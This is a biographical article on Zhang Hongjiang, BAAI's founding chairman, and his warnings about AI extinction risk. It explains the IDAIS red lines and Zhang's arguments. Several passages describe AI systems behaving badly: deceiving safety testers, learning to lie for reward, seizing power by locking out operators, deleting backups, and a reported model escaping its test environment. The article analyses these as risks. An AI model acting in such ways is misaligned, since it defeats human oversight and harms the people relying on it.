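# Zhang Hongjiang: BAAI's founding chairman and his warnings about AI and human survival

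## Career: from Microsoft Research Asia to the Beijing Academy of AI

Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江) is a Chinese computer scientist, technology executive and investor. He helped build Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, ran the software company Kingsoft from 2011 to 2016, and became founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 北京智源人工智能研究院), a non-profit research institute founded in 2018. He has publicly said that AI could lead to human extinction, and in March 2024 he signed a statement by Chinese and Western scientists on things AI systems should never do.

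Many people have issued such warnings, but Zhang's draw attention because he has worked in nearly every part of the industry he is warning about. He has written research papers, managed thousands of engineers and run a listed company. He chaired BAAI when it announced what was then the largest AI model of its type, and he now works for investment firms and sits on corporate boards.

Zhang Hongjiang is easy to confuse with Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤), another computer scientist with a similar past. A photo caption in Microsoft's *Maturing Fast* (2003) names both men, side by side at the same Beijing lab. Zhang Ya-Qin is now dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), which Zhang Hongjiang joined as a visiting professor in 2021. Both attended the March 2024 meeting.

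### Video search, and twelve years at Microsoft

Zhang earned a bachelor's degree at Zhengzhou University and, in 1991, a doctorate in electrical engineering at the Technical University of Denmark. He then worked at the Institute of Systems Science of the National University of Singapore. In 1995 he moved to Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory in California, where he became a research manager, according to the profile in Bit Wise's *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (2024), written for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

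His subject was searching video and images by what they show. A video file is a long series of still pictures with no chapter marks, so someone looking for one scene has to watch the whole thing or rely on labels that a person typed in. Researchers in this field write indexing software that finds where each shot begins and ends, picks a frame or two to represent it, and describes those frames by measurable features such as colour, texture and movement. ITU's *Hongjiang Zhang*, a biography on the site of the UN's telecommunications agency, credits him with pioneering work in the field, four books and over 400 papers. The US National Academy of Engineering elected him in 2022 for his contributions to multimedia computing. None of this work was on AI safety or on large language models, which most of the current worry is about. His claim to speak about those rests more on the work he has managed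 since.

Accounts date the founding of Microsoft's Beijing lab to either 1998 or 1999, and both dates are reasonable. Microsoft (1998) announced the lab in the first week of November 1998 and said it would officially begin operations in January 1999. The company counts from the announcement, and celebrated the lab's fifth anniversary in November 2003. The lab was first called Microsoft Research China and, according to Microsoft's timeline, became Microsoft Research Asia in 2001.

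The ITU biography calls Zhang "a founding member" of Microsoft Research Asia, which is fair if it means one of the early researchers. The managing director at the launch was Kai-Fu Lee, a speech-recognition specialist who had joined Microsoft that July. Bit Wise dates Zhang's return to China to four years after his move to Hewlett-Packard, which would be 1999. That fits *HongJiang Zhang*, a biography from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, which gives him "over 12 years" at Microsoft before he left in 2011. He rose to assistant managing director of the lab, though one later company biography gives his title as deputy.

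His work then moved steadily away from research. In November 2003 Microsoft (2003) announced an Advanced Technology Center inside the Beijing lab, with a plan for 80 engineers and developers in its first year. They would develop the lab's inventions far enough for Microsoft's product groups to use. Zhang became the center's managing director. He was later also chief technology officer of the Asia-Pacific Research and Development Group. Microsoft incorporated the group in 2006, and it had grown to more than three thousand engineers and researchers by the time he left. In 2010 Microsoft named him one of its first ten Distinguished Scientists.

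### Kingsoft and the boardrooms

Kingsoft's board hired Zhang as chief executive with effect from 24 October 2011. The company made office software, security software and online games, and had long been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. In its annual report for 2011, Kingsoft credits Pak Kwan Kau with starting the business in 1988 and describes Lei Jun, by then its chairman, as a co-founder. Bit Wise incorrectly writes that Zhang "founded his own company" in the early 2010s.

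The remark may refer to Kingsoft Cloud, the group's cloud-computing business, which rents out computing power and storage. NTU's biography and SCAI's *Hongjiang Zhang* (2023), a speaker's page from the Singapore Conference on AI, both credit him with founding it while he was at Kingsoft. The biography in AAC Technologies' *Annual Report 2025* lists him only as a former director and chief executive of Kingsoft Cloud. Most likely, he started the cloud business as an executive of the parent company, with the parent's money, rather than setting up a company of his own.

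He left Kingsoft on 1 December 2016. The company's *Retirement of Dr. HongJiang Zhang as Executive Director and Chief Executive Officer* (2016) gives the expiry of his term as the reason, records no disagreement with the board, and adds that he would stay on as a consultant. In 2017 he joined Source Code Capital, a Beijing venture-capital firm whose investments include ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), the delivery company Meituan and the carmaker Li Auto. At some point after leaving Kingsoft, he headed a research centre on technical strategy at ByteDance, according to an undated ITU biography. He also advises the private-equity firm Carlyle.

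By early 2026 his board seats included the carmaker XPeng, the payments company Ant Group and Zepp Health, and he chaired AAC Technologies, which makes speakers, lenses and small motors. AAC's chief executive told shareholders in March 2026 that "the innovation cycle of the AI era has begun", and the company now ships parts for humanoid robots. His role at WIZ.AI, an AI company, is less clear, because SCAI's *Hongjiang Zhang* (2025) lists him as co-founder and chairman in the heading but as an adviser in the text below.

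None of these roles rewards him for talking about human extinction, which counts a little in favour of his sincerity. But he has an obvious commercial interest in whether AI keeps spreading through cars, phones and robots.

### What BAAI is

BAAI opened on 14 November 2018, the day the city announced a plan to promote its AI industry, as Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018) reported. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission launched it with the government of Haidian, the city's university and technology district, according to Beijing Daily. The national science minister and the mayor of Beijing attended the ceremony. Deng's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (2018) describes BAAI as the third in a series of such institutes, after ones for brain research and quantum information, all "under direction and support" of the city and district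 governments.

BAAI's partners included Peking University, Tsinghua University, Baidu, Xiaomi, ByteDance, Meituan and the image-recognition firm Megvii, according to Huanqiu. Much of BAAI's early work was supporting people who kept their jobs elsewhere. Its scholars programme aimed to select 100 researchers in 2019, from senior chief scientists to young academics. By 2021 the institute had 94 part-time scholars and more than 160 full-time staff.

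The Wire China calls BAAI "a state-run research institution", while Zhang's biographies call it non-profit. The descriptions are compatible. LabIndex's *BAAI*, an anonymous web index that cites no sources, gives its legal form as a "private non-enterprise unit" (民办非企业单位), a Chinese category for non-profit organisations outside the formal state sector. But the city and the district created BAAI, direct it and support it. LabIndex also puts its annual budget at 3 to 5 billion yuan, roughly $420 million to $700 million, but this anonymous estimate should be treated with caution.

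Huang Tiejun, a Peking University computer scientist and BAAI's first director, explains the reason for this arrangement in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, a 2026 interview. He argues that a professor can spend a year raising money for a large system, by which time the field has moved on, and that companies dislike paying for unproven approaches. BAAI has steady funding and standing teams, so it can try these approaches first and let companies follow.

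Zhang's title was 理事长, chairman of the council. In Chinese institutions of this kind, the council is the governing board, and the director (院长, also translated as "dean" or "president") runs the research and daily business. Huang was the director for BAAI's first five years. Zhang's biographies don't describe his powers as chairman, so it is hard to say how much he shaped the choice of projects. "Founding chairman" is a safer description of him than "founder." China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), the record of a forum session in Beijing, introduces him as both, but the founding bodies were arms of government, and Deng's report of the launch names the officials and Huang but not Zhang.

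### Principles, models and a blacklisting

BAAI took up the risks of AI early, joining Peking University, Tsinghua University and other Chinese research bodies in May 2019 to publish the Beijing AI Principles, fifteen short guidelines for developing, using and governing AI. Most resemble what many organisations were writing at the time, such as calls to do good, be responsible and control risks. A more unusual one encourages continuous research into the potential risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and of superintelligence, which would go beyond AGI. Because the principles are a collective, non-binding text, they are weak evidence of what Zhang himself thought in 2019.

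The institute was also racing to build large AI models. It announced Wu Dao (悟道) in January 2021 and a second version at the end of May. Wu Dao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI's GPT-3, then the best-known language model, had 175 billion. Wu Dao 2.0 worked with both text and images, and could write poems in classical Chinese, describe a picture, or draw one from a description. Zhang, then still BAAI's chairman, presented the project as an attempt to build the biggest and most powerful model possible.

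Wu Dao's size made it look better than it was. According to LabIndex, BAAI trained the model on far too little data for its number of parameters and later stopped pursuing trillion-parameter models. Its next generation, in 2023, ranged from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, small enough for others to run on ordinary hardware. The episode still matters for understanding Zhang because, although BAAI's researchers built Wu Dao, he was the public face of an effort to make AI as large as possible. Three years later, he endorsed limits on AI.

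In March 2025 the US Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List, alleging that it was developing technology for military purposes. American suppliers now need a licence to sell BAAI goods, software and technology covered by US export rules. In February 2026 *Nature* published BAAI's paper on Emu3, a model that handles text, images and video the same way, by splitting them into small units and predicting the next one.

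By that time Zhang had probably left the chair, most likely in late 2023 or early 2024, though the sources conflict. Tsinghua AIR's *ZHANG Hongjiang joined AIR as Distinguished Visiting Professor* (2021) introduces him as chairman in December 2021. Two years later, the SCAI speaker's page calls him "Chairman" in the heading but chairman of the academic advisory committee in the text. In March 2024 Tsinghua used the advisory title, and the Beijing forum called him "founding chairman", which suggests he had stepped down. According to LabIndex, Huang handed the directorship to Wang Zhongyuan, a former executive of the video company Kuaishou, in February 2024. Huang may have become chairman then, but LabIndex still lists Zhang in that post. Huang certainly held it by 2026.

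### Four terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity's prospects never recover. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm that humanity would survive, such as a pandemic that kills millions. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, which could lead to either kind of disaster but would not necessarily do so.

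The fourth term is the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which translators can render as either "safety" or "security". In English, "safety" usually suggests protection from accidents and unintended behaviour, while "security" suggests protection from attackers or threats to the state. Bit Wise calls the March 2024 meeting that BAAI co-hosted in Beijing the Second International Dialogue on AI Safety. Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024) calls the same event the "Beijing AI Security International Dialogue", and calls BAAI, whose short name in Chinese is Zhiyuan, the "Institute of Wisdom". A Chinese speaker who raises AI *anquan* may mean a model that resists its operators, a stolen database or a danger to the government, and often only the context shows which.

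## The international dialogues and the five red lines

BAAI has held a conference in Beijing every year since 2019. In June 2023, when Zhang was still BAAI's chairman, a forum on AI safety and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want from them) filled the second day. The programme in LongPort's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023) lists Zhang and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, as attendees.

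### Altman, Russell and a conference in Beijing

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened the forum by video link. According to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI's CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023), he told the audience that aligning advanced AI "requires the best minds from around the world", including China's. He then took questions.

Zhang probably asked the questions, as chairman of the host institute, but this is unconfirmed. Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) covers the session but does not name the questioner or quote the questions. It gives little detail about the answers and sometimes garbles them, with "API safety" where Altman apparently meant AGI safety. Altman seems to have spoken in general terms, saying that developers need to learn what users in different countries prefer and that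 he hoped Chinese and American researchers would work together.

That month, Zhang told Knight (2023), a journalist at WIRED, that Altman was "doing humankind a service" by touring the world to talk to governments. He described Chinese researchers as deeply concerned about the new abilities emerging in AI. Several of them, including BAAI's director, had signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of more powerful systems. But Zhang pointed out that BAAI had long concentrated on more immediate risks. He expected it to do more work on alignment, which he called a tricky problem. This position was milder than the one he endorsed nine months later.

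Zhang may have held a public dialogue with Stuart Russell about Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), but neither the date nor the content of such a talk is confirmed. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in the book for machines that remain unsure what people want and so defer to them. At the June 2023 forum, he discussed AI safety on stage with Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, rather than Zhang. Wallstreetcn (2023) reports that Yao wanted a consensus before AGI arrived and an arms race began, while Russell worried about seemingly unconstrained competition between technology companies.

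Speakers at the conference disagreed about extreme risk. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, warned that superintelligence might come much sooner than he used to think. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought AI was nowhere near human-level intelligence and that people could keep future systems under control by choosing their goals well. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's director, announced at the conference that the institute's Wu Dao 3.0 models were now open source, so anyone could download and modify them.

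### Zhang's record at the dialogues

Four months later, Russell, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Zhang Hongjiang was not a convenor, but he signed the statements from the first three meetings.

| Meeting | Dates | Main subject | Zhang Hongjiang |
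|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Registration, audits and shutdown procedures | Signed |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Red lines | Signed |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Emergency plans and safety assurance | Signed |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Deception by AI systems | Not on the list of signatories |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Unconfirmed |

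The "Oxford" meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near the city. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the October dates and credits the statement to 19 people, including both Zhangs. The organisers published the statement on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

The signatories at Oxford wanted governments to make developers register advanced models and submit to outside audits. They also wanted procedures for shutting down an unsafe system immediately, according to the summary of IDAIS (2023). Zhang Hongjiang was one of four signatories affiliated with institutions in mainland China, along with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin.

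CHAI, the Berkeley centre that Russell founded, published a press release about that meeting titled *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. It quotes a "Prof. Zhang" on the need for governments and companies to invest heavily in safety research. This is almost certainly Zhang Ya-Qin, since the other three people quoted are his fellow convenors.

Zhang Hongjiang had a closer institutional connection to the Beijing meeting because the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, hosted it with BAAI. Three of the institute's leaders signed the statement: Zhang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan, its new director. The organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), calls Zhang the founding chairman and Huang the current one, so Zhang had given up the chair by March 2024.

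It's less clear what Zhang did to organize the meeting. The release lists him as a participant. Bit Wise credits him, along with Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Li Hang of ByteDance, with drafting the statement, but this seems to describe the attendees' collective work and doesn't attribute any passage to him. No known account describes him inviting the guests, setting the agenda or raising the money. He may have done some of this, given his position, but the evidence shows only that he took part and signed, and that the institute he used to chair helped host the meeting.

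### The five lines

A red line here is something an AI system should never do or be able to do, whatever the benefit. The scientists who met in Beijing proposed five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wrote that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", whether through misuse or loss of control. They compared the coordination needed now to the coordination that helped avert nuclear war. They described the list as incomplete and planned to add to it at later meetings.

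**Replication or improvement.** The first red line prohibits any AI system that can copy or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies to a model that trains a stronger successor as well as one that copies its own files to another server.

The red line requires human "assistance" as well as approval, but the signatories didn't specify how much of the work people must do. If a laboratory tells a model to design its successor and the model does all the work alone, it has approval but arguably lacks assistance, so on a strict reading it has crossed the line. The rule also uses the words "be able to", so a system that could copy itself unaided would break it even if it never tried.

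**Power seeking.** "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence." This rule prohibits actions, so a system that could seize power but never tries to would comply. Compliance is therefore hard to test before release, when a model has had little chance to act.

The signatories left "unduly" undefined, which causes most of the difficulty. An AI agent that rents an extra server to finish an assigned job has gained a little power, presumably within reason, while one that changes the passwords so that nobody can switch it off has clearly gone too far. Regulators would have to decide the cases in between.

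The red line on weapons mostly concerns what people might do with an AI system's help. It forbids systems that "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, and also rules out breaches of the conventions that ban biological and chemical weapons. Testers need a baseline to judge whether an increase is substantial. A chatbot that repeats a university textbook adds little to what a determined person could find anyway, but one that explains why an attempt failed might add a lot.

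The press release describes this line as a ban on systems that enable "building" such weapons, which is broader than the statement's "design". Read literally, the statement would not cover help with buying equipment for a nuclear weapon that someone else had already designed.

**Cyberattacks.** No AI system should be able to "autonomously execute" cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The statement gives no figure for "serious". "Autonomously" is the more important limit, because it excludes attacks that a criminal runs himself using malicious code written by a model. It isn't obvious whether the red line covers an attack in which a person chooses the target and the system does everything else.

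**Deception.** This line covers only systems that can "consistently" cause their designers or regulators to misunderstand how likely or able they are to cross one of the other four lines. A model would cross it by reliably hiding its knowledge of pathogens during a safety test, if this misled the testers about whether it could help design a weapon. The line doesn't cover a chatbot that lies to a customer about a refund or spreads false news to millions of voters.

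The narrow scope makes sense if the purpose is to protect the other rules, since an inspector can't enforce a ban on self-copying when the system can fake the results. The wording also doesn't require intent, so a model that consistently gave its designers a false picture would cross the line even if nobody could show that it meant to.

These qualifiers probably made it easier for people from different countries and professions to sign. They also make the red lines harder to turn into tests, and are one reason people disagree about whether AI systems have already crossed some of them.

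### How the signatories wanted to enforce them

The plan starts with national governments, which would immediately require developers to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration would help each government see which advanced systems exist on its territory and limit the spread of dangerous ones. The signatories didn't propose specific thresholds.

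This would be awkward for an institute like BAAI. A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers. It has far less control over an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. To stop such a model from spreading, a regulator would have to act before its release.

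National regulators would then adopt requirements that match a common global standard. An international audit would check each country's regulations against that standard, and access to world markets would depend on the result. For example, a country that let its companies train models without testing for self-replication could fail the audit and lose foreign customers for its AI products. This gives governments a commercial reason to regulate, but it works only if the largest markets are willing to block each other's AI products. The signatories called for multilateral institutions with enforcement powers but did not name a body that could do the auditing.

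Developers would have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems won't cross the lines, so regulators wouldn't need to wait for evidence of harm. The statement suggests mathematical proofs, quantitative guarantees or rigorous empirical evaluations. Evaluations are by far the easiest of these to supply for a large neural network, but they can only show that testers failed to make a model misbehave, and can't rule out that somebody else will succeed. How strict the requirement is therefore depends heavily on what regulators accept as convincing.

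The signatories wanted working tests before there was any meaningful risk of a system crossing the lines. To keep up with the technology, they recommended more red teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and automated testing under human supervision. They also called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, a larger share than Zhang publicly suggested later that month.

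Some signatories would have had to carry this out, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese model developer Zhipu AI, and ByteDance's Li Hang. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic among the Beijing signatories.

### The meeting with officials

On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the first head of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and founder of the AI company 01.AI. According to the press release, the group discussed existential risks from AI and the need for international cooperation, and officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement".

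This account comes from the organisers, who had every reason to present the meeting as a success. They don't name or quote the officials, and they report no commitment. Their account is decent evidence that people with some standing in the Chinese government agreed to hear the proposal, but an official risks very little by showing polite interest at a private meeting. There is a separate dispute about whether such statements change policy.

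### Venice and afterwards

Zhang signed again in Venice that September, as did Wang Zhongyuan. The scientists spent much of this meeting on how to enforce the Beijing lines, according to the organisers' *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. They made three proposals in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024):

- International agreements and institutions for emergencies, under which safety authorities would report incidents and prepare contingency plans.
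- A safety assurance framework. As Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets out, developers would have to demonstrate to their own national authorities that their systems won't cross red lines such as those from Beijing.
- Independent research into safety and verification, so that one country can check another's claims about its AI systems.

Zhang's participation after Venice is uncertain. Neither he nor anyone else from BAAI is on the Shanghai list of July 2025, and the organisers don't explain why. He may have stayed away, attended without signing or disagreed with something in the text. The Shanghai statement returned to red lines, this time calling for ones that an international body could verify, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI.

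Zhang's participation in the 2026 London dialogue is unconfirmed. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Zhang Ya-Qin among the leading participants, but not Zhang Hongjiang.

The London declaration addresses people using AI to carry out attacks, a danger that the Beijing red line on cyberattacks largely leaves out. In the full text, published in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories warned that groups or individuals with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They also called for delaying the release of the most capable models where testing warrants it, particularly open-weight models, which a developer can't take back.

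## His argument that AI could threaten human survival

On 24 March 2024, two weeks after the Beijing meeting, Zhang spoke at the China Development Forum, an annual conference run by a research centre of the State Council, China's cabinet. Most of the speech was enthusiastic. He described large AI models as the start of a fourth technological revolution, after those in farming, industry and information. But he warned that the risks of AGI might include human extinction, according to the China Development Research Foundation's published record.

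He has returned to the subject several times since, usually in interviews mostly about something else. None of them contains the whole argument, but together they give a fairly coherent account of it.

### How the argument runs

Zhang's argument starts with how fast machines learn, a point he took from Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton argues that digital systems have an advantage over brains because they can share what they learn. A surgeon needs years to train another surgeon, while a developer can copy everything a model has learned onto a second computer. Zhang described human learning as a nearly flat line and machine learning as an exponential curve. He said that people can't catch up once the curve crosses the line, and that AGI will soon surpass human intelligence in every respect.

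Copying is a real advantage, but the two lines are only a sketch, with no units and no date for the crossing. Zhang also said that models improve by a generation every one or two years, that the cost of training falls to a quarter every 18 months, and that the cost of running a model falls to a tenth every four months. If those rates held, training would cost a sixteenth as much after three years, and running a model would cost a thousandth as much after one. The foundation's record gives no source for these figures. Cheaper models would spread faster, but falling costs don't show that models will overtake people.

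His next point is that general models beat specialised ones. He made this point about software in late March 2024, on a panel in Beijing hosted by The Intellectual (知识分子), a non-profit that publishes on science. In Bit Wise's translation, he said that a company whose specialised model scores 70 points will always be afraid of a general model that scores 90. His example was translation software, which he said had died after ChatGPT came out.

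In Yicai's *专访张宏江* (2026), a September interview with the business journalist Cheng Cheng at a forum in Singapore, Zhang said he was worried that a general model with no special training had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He said the prospect of an AI with an IQ above 140 and a vast store of knowledge was frightening.

IQ is a poor measure of AI ability because the tests rank people against other people, and the Olympiad is a contest for school students. But AI companies were already testing their models on research-level mathematics by then, so his broader claim doesn't depend on a single Olympiad medal.

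Even a brilliant model needs a person to act on its answers if it can only answer questions. Zhang expects this to change. In the March 2024 speech he described a robot that is told to pick the extinct animal out of a pile of toys and works out that this means the dinosaur. He presented this as exciting progress towards what he called "action systems". In September 2025 he told a conference in Shanghai that huge numbers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, would soon trade data and even tasks with each other (Li Wenyao, 2025, *2025外滩大会*).

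A year later he told Yicai that the most important directions for agents were long memory and self-improvement, and that both would make them more dangerous. (The article prints "self-purification", 自我净化, almost certainly a typo for "self-evolution", 自我进化.) He didn't explain why memory would be dangerous, but an agent that remembers months of work can carry a mistake or a plan from one task to the next, and safety testers who examine a fresh copy won't see either.

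Self-improvement matters more to his argument. If a system can redesign itself, each version may be better at designing the next, and people have less time to check each one.

### Harm that nobody intends

Zhang told Yicai that AI can cause harm in three ways: bad people can misuse a model, someone can build a malicious one, or a model built with good intentions can do unexpected damage while carrying out a task. He fears the last case most because such a model "has the ability to design its own behaviors without realizing the risks involved" (Yicai Global, *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*, 2026).

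When a person misuses a model, a company can refuse the request, close the account or call the police, and the request itself often reveals the misuse. If a model is malicious, a government can investigate or punish whoever built it. These defences can fail, but in both cases there is someone to act against.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to cut the company's storage costs, and the agent deletes the only backups. Neither the manager nor the agent's developers intended harm, and a filter for dangerous requests would not flag this one. The agent itself chose the step that caused the damage, so someone has to anticipate that step or notice it in time. This gets harder as agents take more steps and work faster.

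The weakest part of Zhang's case is the step from deleted backups to human extinction, a far greater harm, because he doesn't describe a specific route from one to the other. The most natural way to complete the argument is through loss of control. If a system improves itself faster than people can check it, and continues its task when they try to stop it, an accident could keep growing. The system would have to be both able and inclined to resist people. A highly capable system is more likely to be able to resist, but a separate argument is needed to show that it would be inclined to.

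In a conversation in December 2025, Zhang said that models might learn to lie as they learn to earn rewards, as reported in *World Models Are Now a Strategic Battleground, Says Zhang Hongjiang* (zhangxinyue, 2025) on the technology site TMTPost. Developers often train a model by scoring its answers and strengthening whatever earned a high score. If the scorer can't tell a correct answer from a convincing false one, training rewards both. A well-meant system could become deceptive this way without anyone intending it, which would make it harder to catch before it does damage.

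### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Zhang has named different AI risks as his greatest worry over time. In March 2024 he was most frightened by the possibility of a system that could improve itself. That June, the Financial Times article *Zhang Hongjiang, founder of BAAI* (2024) quoted him in its headline as saying that "AI systems should never be able to deceive humans". This goes further than the red line he had signed three months earlier, which does not cover lies to ordinary users. He was still focused on deception in December 2025. By September 2026 he was most afraid of a well-meant system that does harm by accident.

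These worries are compatible, and the change in emphasis probably reflects events. In 2024 he relied on Hinton's reasoning and talked about systems that did not exist yet. In 2026 he could point to a real case, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment that July. He told Yicai the escape mattered because nobody had designed the model to do harm, rather than because of how much harm it did.

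His language about the outcome became slightly less stark. He spoke of "extinction" in both of his March 2024 appearances, but of risks to humanity's "future survival" in the 2026 interview. He also said today's leading models were not yet that "crazy", and that researchers were worried about where such rapid improvement would lead. His warning is therefore a forecast about future systems, and the July incident supports only the part about unintended harm.

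### The nuclear comparison

At the March 2024 panel, Zhang said he had been surprised to hear at a closed-door AI meeting that 95% of research and development spending on nuclear power plant equipment goes to safety, a figure he believed was correct. He asked whether 10% or 15% of AI spending shouldn't go to safety too, given that AI "may also lead to human extinction".

Zhang told Yicai that the comparison came from the first IDAIS meeting, in October 2023, where a professor from the University of California, Berkeley, asked the participants what share of research funding for nuclear power stations goes to safety. The professor was probably Stuart Russell, who helped convene the meeting, but it could also have been Dawn Song, another Berkeley professor, who signed the statement too, according to the list published by CHAI. The closed-door meeting Zhang mentioned in 2024 was probably the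 same one, though he had also attended the Beijing dialogue shortly before the panel.

Yicai's account does little to confirm the 95% figure. When Zhang put the professor's question to Cheng, the journalist guessed 95%. Zhang replied that nuclear plants can't be allowed to go wrong, and that the single accident at Chernobyl had caused decades of disaster. Cheng may have known the figure from Zhang's earlier remarks, in which case the guess isn't independent evidence. Yicai's English version says only that "the majority" of the funding goes to safety.

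The 95% figure is best treated as an anecdote, because there doesn't seem to be any published statistic behind it. Neither of Zhang's accounts gives a country, a year or a definition of safety research, and the definition could change the figure enormously. Better fuel rods, for example, can make a reactor both safer and cheaper to run, so counting all work on fuel as safety research would give a much higher share than counting none of it.

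Zhang's proposal doesn't really need it. Even if the true share were 40%, nuclear power would still be spending far more of its research money on safety than he was asking of AI. But the comparison can't tell anyone what the right share for AI is, and he didn't explain how he got from 95% to 10% or 15%. Suppose an AI company spends $10 billion a year on research:

| Share for safety | Safety research | All other research |
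|---|---|---|
| 10%, Zhang's lower figure | $1.0 billion | $9.0 billion |
| 15%, his higher figure | $1.5 billion | $8.5 billion |
| One third, the IDAIS target | $3.3 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 95%, the nuclear figure | $9.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

The one-third target, which Zhang had signed in October 2023 and again in Beijing in March 2024, would give safety more than twice as much as 15%, the higher of his two figures. He hasn't explained the difference, but he may have thought a general audience would find 10% or 15% more realistic, or meant it as a bare minimum. In the 2026 interview he called current spending far from adequate but gave no target.

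Any such target has a loophole, because the company decides what to call safety research. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product. A company that relabeled $1 billion of this work as safety research would reach 10% without doing anything new.

### What he wants done

At the panel, Zhang said every AI model should have to pass safety certification before release. At the forum, he asked for red lines, better governance and more research into technology to keep AI from crossing those lines. He said none of this would work without cooperation between scientists and policymakers in different countries.

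His 2026 proposals put more weight on testing and outside supervision. He wanted developers to work harder on testing whether models are reliable and safe, not just on making them more capable. He also thought countries would need to coordinate and supervise AI across borders, because individual countries and companies couldn't be relied on to restrain themselves while they were competing.

Certification would help most with faults that appear during testing and stay the same afterwards. It would suit the agents Zhang fears less well, since a system that remembers and improves itself may soon differ from the one that passed. It would also have come too late for the July 2026 incident, which happened during testing. The Oxford statement addresses this better because it would require developers of the most advanced systems to satisfy regulators during training as well as before release. Zhang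 signed it but didn't mention this requirement in the panel or the Yicai interview.

He acknowledges that international supervision would be hard. He told Yicai that nuclear tests and facilities leave physical traces that other countries can detect with satellites and seismometers, while an AI model is software and much harder to track. A few states run most nuclear testing, whereas many companies develop advanced AI and are competing for profit and market position. He explains the problem well, but he has not said who would do the inspecting or what they would look for.

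### Jobs are a separate question

Zhang often talks about unemployment alongside extinction, and he links both to machines learning faster than people. In earlier technological revolutions, people who lost their jobs eventually found new kinds of work. At the forum he argued that machines will take the new jobs too if they learn faster than people. But he added that unemployment was not the most frightening prospect.

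The forecasts of mass unemployment and human extinction need different evidence. AI could cause mass unemployment just by doing most work better or more cheaply than people, even if it obeyed every instruction. To cause extinction, it would have to do enormous harm that nobody managed to stop. The replacement of legal assistants by AI is therefore very weak evidence about whether AI will escape human control.

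His forecast for jobs has become bleaker. At the March 2024 panel he expected AI to replace workers of average skill and most assistants and analysts, but not to threaten the best people. White-collar workers would probably be affected first, and manual workers later as robots improved. He mentioned an author's prediction that only 3% of people would have jobs, but said it wasn't his own. He also brought up Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer. Kasparov had expected machines to help human players, but the best chess programs no longer need human help.

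By December 2025 he was saying that superintelligence was "fundamentally eliminating work itself". His example was truck driving, which he said provides 2 million jobs in the United States. He discussed a universal basic income and new taxes as possible responses, and was interested in President Trump's plan for children's investment accounts because it would give people a share in the growth instead of a fixed payment. He advised students to develop curiosity and creativity, which he said AI cannot replicate. This advice is hard to reconcile with the end of work itself, unless he expects creative work to survive.

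### The investor who sees no bubble

Zhang is also an investment partner at Source Code Capital, and he has consistently defended heavy spending on AI. At the March 2024 panel he called Sam Altman's reported plan to raise $7 trillion for chips a reasonable projection of what AGI might need. In Shanghai in September 2025 he said the big American technology companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI that year. At the end of 2025 he said there was no bubble in AI infrastructure, and he told Yicai in September 2026 that he hadn't changed his mind.

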